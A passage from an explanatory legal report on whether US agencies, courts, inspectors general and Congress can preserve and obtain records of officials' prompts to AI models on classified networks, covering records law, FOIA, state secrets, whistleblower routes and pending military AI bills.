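Anthropic's usage policy gave the company little basis for demanding an explanation. The policy banned lethal autonomous warfare, so a strike that a human had approved would probably not have broken it, even if Claude had suggested the target. Anthropic still had a safety reason to want the records, because if Claude had misread old intelligence about the building, the company's engineers could have tried to correct the fault before it affected another strike. They would have needed the prompts, Claude's answers,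 the intelligence it received and a record of what the human reviewers checked. Newsweek reported in November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Terms like OpenAI's might have put a cleared engineer inside Central Command, close enough to find out what the model had contributed. She could not have told her chief executive unless he was also cleared, and even then he could not have told Bloomberg. The public would not have known whether he lacked the information or was not allowed to share it.

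## Must the government keep the records, and can the public or a litigant obtain them?

When the government holds the only records of a classified deployment, outsiders can read them only if an agency keeps them and the law gives someone a right to see them. Federal law requires agencies to keep some prompts and lets them delete others, and the agencies mostly decide which is which. Anyone may request the records an agency has kept, but classification gives the agency strong grounds to refuse.

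### When a prompt becomes a federal record

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Information that an agency made or received in connection with public business is a federal record if the agency has preserved it, or if it is "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because the information is valuable in itself. Format and classification make no difference, so a Top Secret file can be a federal record. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but the act does not stop it from deleting information that is not a record.

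National Archives memo AC 11.2026, of 21 August 2026, explains how these conditions apply to AI. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official who said that more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May.

Under the memo, using an AI platform does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what people do with it afterwards. A prompt is probably a record if the agency saves it in one of its own systems and someone circulates it or uses it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. Search results that nobody acts on are probably not records. The agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that only sits on a commercial platform such as ChatGPT.

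The National Archives treats audit trails the same way. An agency may log everything its employees do in an AI system, but "mere retention" of that log in the system does not make it a federal record. In one of the memo's examples, the log becomes a record when a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, copies the log of that employee's AI use over a certain period, and relies on it in an investigation. A product's audit trail that a user switches on only to jog her own memory is probably a personal file.

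An investigator can turn a log into a federal record by capturing it, but until then the Federal Records Act does not protect it from deletion, so it may be gone before anyone can capture it. Cybersecurity rules may preserve evidence that someone logged in, but not necessarily what she typed.

Even a prompt that qualifies as a record may be kept only briefly. If the agency needs it for less than 180 days, and not for any legal or financial obligation, it is a "transitory" record that the agency can destroy when it is no longer useful. Material used to create a later record is "intermediary", and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later record exists. Finished work follows the ordinary schedule for its type, so an agency must keep a report written with AI for as long as any other report of that kind.

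The memo has no separate rules for classified prompts. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, issued guidance on AI and classified information. *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) bans agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The notice sets no period for keeping what staff enter into approved systems.

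### The analyst's profile under the memo

The National Archives lists six factors for agencies to consider, and they favor different answers depending on what the intelligence analyst does with her profile of the citizen. She might send it to her supervisor, who relies on it to open an investigation, or she might read it, close the window and tell nobody.

| Factor | The supervisor relies on the profile | The analyst reads it and does nothing |
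|---|---|---|
| Use in official business | Yes | Probably not |
| Reliance in a decision | Yes | No |
| Circulation to others | Yes | No |
| Integration into the agency's systems | Yes, in the case file | Only in the AI system's log |
| Agency control | Yes | Yes |
| Another business or legal reason to keep it | Yes, the investigation | Only if a separate rule applies |

If the supervisor relies on the profile, it is a federal record, and the agency must keep it for as long as its schedule for investigations requires. But the agency could call the prompt an intermediary record and destroy it once the profile exists. A reviewer who had only the profile could not tell whether the analyst had asked for evidence of a particular crime or for everything about the man.

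An agency could prevent this by putting the prompt in the case file. In an example from the memo, an agency requires staff who handle freedom of information requests to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, because they may later have to show a court how they searched.

If the analyst does nothing with the profile, both the profile and her prompt are probably non-records, and the Federal Records Act would let the agency delete them the same day. That seems reasonable if she typed the wrong name, but it is more worrying if the citizen is her former husband and she wanted to find out where he was sleeping. The memo classifies material about private matters as personal files, so a purely personal motive would make her query less likely to count as a record, at least until someone investigated her.

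An intermediate case would arise if the profile persuaded the analyst not to recommend an investigation. She would have relied on it in a decision, but nobody would have acted on it in the usual sense. The memo gives each agency "principal responsibility" for deciding what is a record, but the analyst may be the only person who knows that the profile influenced her decision.

### Does the memo shield decisions from oversight?

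*Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight" when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) objected that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy.

The concern that records will be lost is most serious when a conversation with a model replaces paperwork. An official who asks her staff for options usually leaves emails or a written briefing behind. If she asks a model instead and then announces a decision, the conversation may be the only evidence of her reasons. It would count as a record if she relied on it, but someone still has to recognise that and save it.

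The memo's approach has a basis in the statute, which covers only information that is preserved or appropriate for preservation and so never required agencies to keep every note. Agencies have also long treated rough notes and private calendars as personal files if nobody else used them. Courts have made a similar distinction in disputes over public access. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a senior Justice Department official's appointment calendars were personal, but that the daily agendas his office circulated to staff were agency records.

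Privacy is another reason not to keep every record. A permanent archive of prompts would hold profiles of many people the government had no good reason to keep files on. A citizen might prefer the agency to delete his profile, provided somebody could first check whether an analyst had abused her access.

But an AI log differs from an analyst's notebook. The analyst chooses whether to write a note and keeps it in her desk, while an agency-wide log is created automatically on machines the agency controls, and the agency can use it to discipline her. It is hard to see why an agency should be able to treat the log as official evidence when it investigates an employee but as disposable the rest of the time.

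A better rule would be to keep every log for a fixed period and then delete those nobody needs. GSA already does this with the raw text on USAi, but it keeps the text for only 30 days, which is a short time for uncovering an abuse. State law can be stricter than the federal memo. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that in North Carolina, retention rules apply to both prompts and the records AI generates, and officials generally cannot destroy public records unless a retention schedule allows it.

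Federal agencies could adopt such a rule without waiting for a new memo. The National Archives requires agencies' policies on AI materials to make "proper scrutiny by the Congress" possible and to protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. An agency could reasonably cite either requirement to justify keeping its analysts' logs.

Private citizens have limited power to enforce the Federal Records Act. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the appeals court in Washington let them challenge an agency's record-keeping guidelines, but not sue to stop employees from destroying records in breach of those guidelines. The court later held in the same litigation that printouts could not adequately replace electronic messages because they could omit details such as who had received a message and when. A plaintiff could make a similar argument against an agency that saved a model's answer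 but discarded the prompt, the time and the user's name.

### White House records

Congress passed the Presidential Records Act of 1978 after Watergate. The act covers the president, the vice president and the staff who advise them. It makes a president's official records public property (Melendez, 2026, *History depends on records that weren’t built to last*).

The Presidential Records Act covers material that the president or his staff create or receive in the course of official duties. Unlike the Federal Records Act, it does not also require that the material be preserved or appropriate for preservation. An aide's prompt about official business could therefore be a presidential record even if she never used the answer. The act excludes diaries and similar private notes that play no part in government business.

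The public must wait much longer for presidential records than for agency records. It cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some, including classified ones, for up to 12 years. A sitting president manages his own records but must seek the Archivist's views before destroying any.

This law matters for classified AI because it covers the National Security Council, which coordinates military and intelligence policy from the White House. If a Pentagon analyst and a council staff member asked the same model the same question on a Secret network, different laws would govern their prompts.

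The Trump administration disputes that Congress can impose these duties, and in April 2026 the Justice Department argued that the act was unconstitutional. CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that the White House counsel then told staff they needed to preserve work-related texts on personal devices only if the messages were the sole record of an official action or were otherwise unique. CREW is a watchdog group that sued over the policy. In Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026), a White House spokesperson said that staff cannot delete emails and documents from the White House system and must take training on keeping records.

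On 20 May, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to comply with the act. The government appealed, and NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) previewed the government's argument that White House papers belong to Trump. At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on the president's authority over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. If the government wins, the president might be free to discard White House prompts, including his own chatbot conversations, which are the subject of a letter from the House.

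### Requests for AI logs

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that material is an agency record under FOIA only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The Federal Records Act uses a different test, so a log could be disposable under that act and still be open to a FOIA request while it exists. The tests overlap, though, because courts deciding whether an agency controls a document also consider whether the agency's staff relied on it.

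*Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), a Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition article by media lawyer Steve Zansberg, reported in September that no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state equivalent to officials' conversations with chatbots. Zansberg argues that existing principles favour disclosure when the conversations concern official work.

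Some state and local governments have released records of their employees' AI use. In 2025 journalists used Washington state's public records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from two cities. City workers, including mayors' staff, had used ChatGPT for policy documents, grant applications and replies to the public. The logs showed that half of a letter in which Bellingham's mayor sought state funds for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. They also revealed alleged bid-rigging. The finished documents might never have exposed either. The Texas Department of Transportation also released employees' ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

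Other governments have refused. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats, citing exemptions for deliberations and for work prepared for elected officials. At the federal level, the advocacy group Democracy Forward asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Government Efficiency (Trump's cost-cutting team) for the prompts and answers they had used in making policy. Both denied the requests. HUD withheld more than 100 documents, citing, among other grounds, an "AI privilege" that does not exist in law.

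HUD also relied on the deliberative process privilege, which falls under FOIA's Exemption 5 and protects frank discussion before an agency makes a decision. This argument is more serious, because officials might ask fewer candid questions if they expected the questions to become public. It is weaker for the model's answers, because a model has no career that disclosure could harm, but an answer may reveal what the official asked.

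On 31 July 2026 The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, asked the Pentagon for records of how senior defence officials use generative AI. It sued on 15 September after the department failed to produce them, according to *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) by Democracy Defenders Fund, which represents The War Horse. The suit covers records created by Hegseth, his deputy and other leaders. The War Horse wants to find out, among other things, whether these officials have put classified information into commercial products.

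A request can also be harder to fulfill if a company holds the logs. In FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether an agency could search records kept in an AI company's storage. In 2007, Congress extended FOIA to records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. Lawyers could dispute whether a provider's abuse-monitoring log serves that purpose or only the provider's own.

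Delay may defeat a request even when the law favours it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies had a record 1.7 million requests and a record backlog in the 2025 fiscal year. Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, found that the Pentagon's oldest pending request was nearly 4,400 days (about 12 years) old. Federal rules forbid agencies to destroy records that someone has requested, but a requester who wants raw USAi text has to ask within the 30 days that GSA keeps it.

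### When the logs are classified

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, such as intelligence sources and methods under the National Security Act. The log of an analyst's work on a Secret network could easily qualify under both. A judge can inspect withheld documents in private, but courts usually give considerable weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why disclosure would be harmful.

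Even when a record contains secret information, an agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the rest. That might include the number of prompts on a classified system in a year. The Pentagon has chosen to publish that figure for GenAI.mil. Users' names and questions would be much harder to obtain, and the agency could argue that even monthly totals would reveal when an operation was under way.

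The government is unlikely to release an analyst's prompts, judging by a recent case in which it refused to release even its policy framework for AI companies. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for records of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models before release. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). For the seven-page framework itself, it cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

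Protect Democracy received an index describing each document. Someone who asks an intelligence agency for records about himself may not get even that, because agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which is known as a Glomar response. In *Wilner v. NSA* (2009), lawyers for Guantánamo detainees asked whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their communications, and a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to say. If the citizen asked for the analyst's profile, he could expect the same refusal whether or not the profile existed.

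### Suing the government

A party to an ordinary lawsuit can demand AI logs from its opponent, as the news publishers did in their suit against OpenAI. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a court that ordered a private litigant to hand over all the prompts and outputs from an AI-assisted investigation it planned to use as evidence, including failed attempts. The court reasoned that the other side could not test the evidence fairly if it saw only the successful queries.

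An agency could face the same demand. The National Archives memo does not cover evidence in litigation, so an agency that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve prompts that are not federal records. But the citizen must first show standing, meaning that the government's conduct has caused him a concrete injury that a court can remedy.

To sue over surveillance, people must show that it affects them, and secrecy makes that difficult. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a foreign-intelligence surveillance law. They believed the government was probably intercepting their calls with people abroad, but could not prove it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that their fears were too speculative to let them sue. A few months later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked an order requiring Verizon to give the NSA its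 customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, needed that leak to show that its own records were being collected. In 2015 an appeals court held that it had standing to challenge the phone-records programme.

The citizen might lack standing to sue even if he could prove that the profile existed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. The others could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a profile that never left a classified log. The citizen could reply that an unlawful government search is itself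 an injury, but he would have to show that a search occurred, which is harder if the agency bought the data.

If a litigant established standing, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Court could have checked the claim of secrecy by reading the accident report, but it let the Air Force withhold the report without doing so. When the report became public about half a century later, it described maintenance failings and said little about the secret equipment on board.

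The state secrets privilege can end a case. The Wikimedia Foundation sued the NSA over its interception of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court found that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to continue, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. A suit over classified prompts could fail the same way, since the agency's best defence might be the secret reason an analyst made the request.

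The citizen would have more leverage as a defendant in a criminal trial. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, and the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in place of the secret original. If the government refuses to disclose something the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charges. But these protections help only if the government prosecutes him and his lawyers learn that the profile matters to the case. If the analyst's query gave investigators a lead and they gathered their evidence by other means, the defence might never hear of the query.

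## Can inspectors general and Congress read the records?

Inspectors general, congressional committees, the Government Accountability Office and a privacy board have a legal right to see government secrets that the public and most litigants can't. An agency or the president can obstruct each of them, and none has publicly reported reading the prompts that officials typed into a frontier model on a classified network.

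### Inspectors general

An inspector general (IG) is an internal watchdog at an executive branch agency. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives IGs timely access to all records available to their agency. Congress strengthened that wording in 2016, after Justice Department lawyers argued that other laws let the department withhold certain files. An IG can also subpoena documents from companies.

The Pentagon's inspector general (IG) could therefore ask for the log of prompts and risk scores from Claude Gov, and could subpoena an integrator for its copy of the log. The IG could do both even if the log did not count as a federal record, provided nobody had deleted it.

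The secretary of defense can stop such an inquiry if he decides that doing so is necessary to preserve national security interests. His power covers audits, investigations and subpoenas that need information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence, among other matters. An inquiry into what an intelligence analyst typed on a Secret network would almost certainly qualify. The CIA director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general.

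Neither the secretary nor the CIA's director can use this power without telling Congress. If the secretary halts an inquiry, the IG has 30 days to inform the armed services committees and other oversight committees, and the secretary then has 30 days to give his reasons. The CIA's director must give his reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The committees can't restart the inquiry, but they would know what to ask about.

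A president can also remove the IG. On 24 January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the IGs sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the IGs because Trump could give the notice and fire them again. An IG who is fired after asking for records that the White House wants to protect may therefore not get the job back, even after winning in court.

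In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to carry out its AI strategy. The delay had left the office's responsibilities unclear. The evaluation examined how the department manages AI, which is a different kind of inquiry from reading users' prompts.

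The IG's investigation of Hegseth's messages is a better guide to how such an inquiry might go. In March 2025 Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal to share details of coming air strikes in Yemen, in a group chat that accidentally included the editor of *The Atlantic*. The IG could criticise the head of its own department, and found that Hegseth had broken department policy by using his personal phone and a commercial app. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Signal had automatically deleted some messages, so the investigators relied partly on the transcript that the magazine had published. If records were deleted from a classified network, a journalist would be unlikely to have a copy.

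If the analyst had looked up her former husband, an IG would be well placed to investigate. Investigators could compare her prompt with the case file and ask her to explain it. If her director had ordered a profile of a journalist, the investigators would have the same right to the records, but the director or the secretary might be able to halt the inquiry.

### Reports from cleared employees

An IG has to know which records to ask for, and may learn this from someone who saw the misuse. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" that involves classified information. The term covers a serious abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not disagreements over policy.

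The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general (IG), who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the IG rejects the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

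An agency can delay a complaint, as happened with the best-known one under this law. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, and that officials had moved the record of the call to a system for especially sensitive secrets. The intelligence community's IG, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised that it did not meet the legal definition. The committees received it in late September, after Atkinson told them it existed. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

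An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw an analyst compile an illegal profile of an American could use this route if she worked as a contractor to an intelligence agency. It would help her less if what she saw was legal but broke OpenAI's contract, since officials could call that a commercial dispute or a disagreement over policy.

The law forbids agencies from retaliating against people who make protected disclosures. But intelligence employees who suffer reprisals generally have to complain to an IG, because the law does not let them sue. The 2025 dismissals therefore weaken these employees' protection as well as the IGs' independence.

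### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency in the executive branch with up to five members. It can see classified records from any department and interview staff. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the board reports this to the agency's head, and the law directs the head to provide the material. The board cannot subpoena a company itself, but it can ask the attorney general to do so.

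Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism measures. The board could examine how agencies use AI to search for terrorists, but a profile of a journalist suspected of leaking would probably fall outside its remit. The law also denies it access to information about covert action, meaning operations in which the government hides its role.

In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, and the law requires three for a quorum. In May a judge ordered him to reinstate two of the removed members, but in July an appeals court suspended the order while the case continued. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations, and a president can prevent a quorum by not nominating new members.

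### What the committees can demand

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the strongest claim to the records. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones, and to hand over any material on those activities that either committee requests for its work. A committee could therefore request a month of an agency's prompts without a subpoena. Committee members do not need clearances to read them, but their staff do.

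An agency would have two main grounds for resisting a congressional request for records. First, its duty to inform Congress applies only with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which officials can cite when they offer a briefing instead of documents. Second, covert action has separate rules that let the president limit the most sensitive notices to eight congressional leaders. A committee that receives only briefings depends on officials to choose what matters, and an agency that never reviews its own logs will not find abuses in them to report.

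The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write the annual defence authorization act. The law requires the department to notify them within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture missions and cyber operations, but no similar rule covers the use of AI. If a combatant command used Claude to help pick targets, the Pentagon could treat this as part of a military operation rather than an intelligence activity, and so report it only to the armed services committees. They can hold up funds or nominations until they get an answer, but an individual member has much less influence. Warren, who sits on the Senate committee, was still asking the Pentagon in July for the terms of its AI contracts.

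Committees of both chambers can issue subpoenas, but they depend on others to enforce them. If an official refuses to comply, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the official in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, and it has long held that it will not prosecute an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential. The chamber can sue instead, but that is slow. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

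A committee could also subpoena a company that holds the logs. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded that AT&T hand over letters in which the FBI had asked for its help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington declined to rule entirely for either side and told them to negotiate. When the talks failed, the court set out a procedure for the subcommittee's staff to inspect a sample of unedited documents.

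A subpoena to Microsoft or Amazon for the logs of a Secret cloud could lead to the same kind of fight. The government would be in a stronger position than it was against AT&T, because the logs are on a network it controls and it could argue that the company has no right to remove them. Anthropic could not comply with a similar subpoena, because it has none of the Pentagon's prompts.

### What the minority can do

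A committee acts by majority vote or through its chair, so the minority party cannot issue a subpoena. Minority members can write letters, question witnesses and ask for briefings, but an agency can usually ignore their requests without legal consequences.

A partial exception is a 1928 law that requires executive agencies to provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the corresponding Senate committee, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. In 2020 an appeals court let House Democrats sue under this law over records of Trump's Washington hotel. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the Democrats dropped their suit, and in 2023 the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling. The courts have therefore not settled whether members can sue to enforce the law.

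Letters from members of Congress can still have an effect. In November 2025 Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, alleged that a Justice Department official had conducted government business on apps that automatically delete messages. Raskin could not compel an answer, but the National Archives, which is responsible for federal records, then asked the department to respond within 30 days.

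### The letter on the president's chatbots

On 1 October 2026, TIME reported that Trump spent hours questioning Grok, xAI's chatbot, during a December 2025 meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. According to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that Grok's answer decided the matter.

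On 28 October, Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the Oversight Committee, wrote to Trump about the report. They told him that prompts he and his advisers had used in official duties, and the answers, belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve them (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

The two lawmakers also cited a CNN report, rather than any notice from the Pentagon, about a near miss at sea. The military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Even a reviewer who suspected no wrongdoing could use the log of such an error to check whether the model invented the claim or the author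 misread a correct answer.

Raskin and Garcia requested a briefing on retention policies, contracts with suppliers, ways of detecting violations, cybersecurity, access to the data, and past incidents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They set a deadline of 11 November. They did not ask for the chats themselves. Starting with these subjects was sensible, because a committee that knows which logs exist can write a more precise subpoena.

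The only known reply is one sentence from a White House official, who told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. This leaves open whether anyone kept the Grok conversations, since the official could believe the law does not require it. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

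The Democrats won control of the House on 3 November. When the new Congress meets in January, they will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony (NPR, *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, 2026). Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) reported that Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair their committees if the party won. Democrats will also hold majorities on the House intelligence and armed services committees, which matters more for classified logs.

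Until January the two men can only ask. Their letter isn't a court order, but it gives the White House notice that investigators may want the chats, so a later deletion would be harder to explain as routine. Officials who destroy documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry can also face criminal charges.

The chats may be a low priority. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Lawyer up’* that Garcia told the Trump family's businesses to expect the first subpoenas. NPR's list of likely subjects also includes Musk and the war in Iran, and an inquiry into either could lead to AI logs.

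If Garcia does subpoena the White House, Trump could claim executive privilege. The committee could reply that a commercial chatbot is not a presidential adviser, and that Trump had already shared his words with a private company. It could also subpoena that company, which operates Grok's commercial service from outside the government, for any copy it had kept. Success would set a useful precedent, but with a classified deployment, the agency under investigation might be the only source from which the committee could seek the records.

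### The Government Accountability Office

Congress also has its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Agencies must give GAO the information it needs, and the head of GAO can sue an agency that refuses, except over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

A 2010 law required the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access to the intelligence agencies. Under the resulting directive, ICD 114, agencies must cooperate and may not refuse merely because information is classified. However, they should generally not give GAO material for reviews of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques. The analyst's prompts would almost certainly fall into that category. GAO would struggle to find out what she asked the model, though it could probably learn how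 many people her agency had trained to use it.

GAO has better access to the Pentagon's general management, and reported on its AI safeguards on 14 October 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. By February the department had counted 378 uses of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division in charge of the programme had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

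The division is part of the CDAO, which used to report to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the department made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who led the department's case against Anthropic, holds that post. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

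GAO also found that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were incomplete.

GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the model's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent wrote that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Ten examples cannot represent the whole department, and GAO does not claim they do, but the Marine Corps answer suggests that some safeguards were not available for models on classified networks.

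The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but GAO cannot order the department to carry them out. The audit took two years and covered policies and staffing, not anyone's prompts. An agency that kept logs for 30 days would delete them before an audit of that length ended, so GAO would have to ask the agency to preserve them at the start.

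### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The main proposals of 2026 would not give Congress a clear right to usage records, though new legislation could. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a Senate bill that Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October, is about dangers at the companies, such as spies who steal model weights. Vincent reports that the secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

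Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on 2 June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). That month, Representative Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a weaker measure for the House version of the defence authorization bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Proposal | What contractors must report | Deadline | Who receives it | What Congress would get |
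|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks-Gillibrand bill, October | Security incidents, such as stolen weights | 72 hours | The Defense Department | No usage records, as Vincent describes it |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill, October | Material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | Seven days | The Defense Department | The same |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill, October | Confirmation that their information on security and access to weights is still accurate | At least every 90 days | The Defense Department | The same |
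| Gillibrand's bill, June | Theft of weights, foreign interference, supply-chain attacks and tampering | 72 hours | The under secretary for research and engineering | Notice within seven days |
| Gillibrand's bill, June | Serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | Seven days | The under secretary for research and engineering | Notice within seven days |
| Jackson's amendment, June | Nothing, because the guidance is voluntary | – | – | One report by July 2028 |

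Gillibrand's June bill comes closer to the analyst's case. It would generally forbid the Pentagon from using AI to compile a dossier on an American in the United States, with exceptions including one for counterintelligence against a specific threat. The ban would apply to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies but not to the CIA or the FBI.

The June bill also lists this kind of analysis among its "high-consequence" uses. Before approving such a use, a senior official would have to make sure the system kept logs good enough for oversight and investigation. An IG would then have a better chance of finding the analyst's prompt and checking whether one of the exceptions applied.

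The bill does not say how long the department must keep the logs, and it gives Congress no right to inspect them. The armed services committees would get an annual briefing and advance notice of each new category of high-consequence use, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon must also report incidents to them, but these mostly involve attacks on a model or a model's own behaviour. If an official misused a model that worked properly, the committees would hear of it only if the secretary decided that the incident required notice. The bill would still help a committee willing to issue a subpoena, because the logs it sought would be more likely to exist.

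### The defence authorization acts

The defence authorization act is the most likely vehicle for these ideas because Congress passes one every year. The 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a committee to study advanced AI, and to tell Congress when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons. None of these provisions gives a congressional committee access to prompts.

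The act for 2027 was still pending in early November, when industry groups were trying to attach a cybersecurity law to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks told Fox that he worked on insider-threat reporting for AI contractors as part of the defence bill. Jackson's amendment would produce only advice that companies could ignore and one report to Congress. Neither proposal, as described, would let Congress see how officials use the models.

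More reports to Congress might not help much. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports a year by 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and officials now use AI to draft some of them (Fortune, 2026). A committee would need some of the underlying logs to check such a report.

The new House majority could add a right to inspect the records to a later defence bill, but the clause would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. A subpoena needs neither, so it is the more likely way to obtain the records over the next two years.

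## Has a court or independent body audited queries of classified systems before?

The closest American precedent concerns searches of intercepted messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government compel phone and internet companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The collection includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans, and analysts can later search it for an American by name. A federal court supervises these searches, but it mostly reads government lawyers' reports about the logs of them. Some other democracies have outside bodies that can inspect the records directly.

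### How an audited search works

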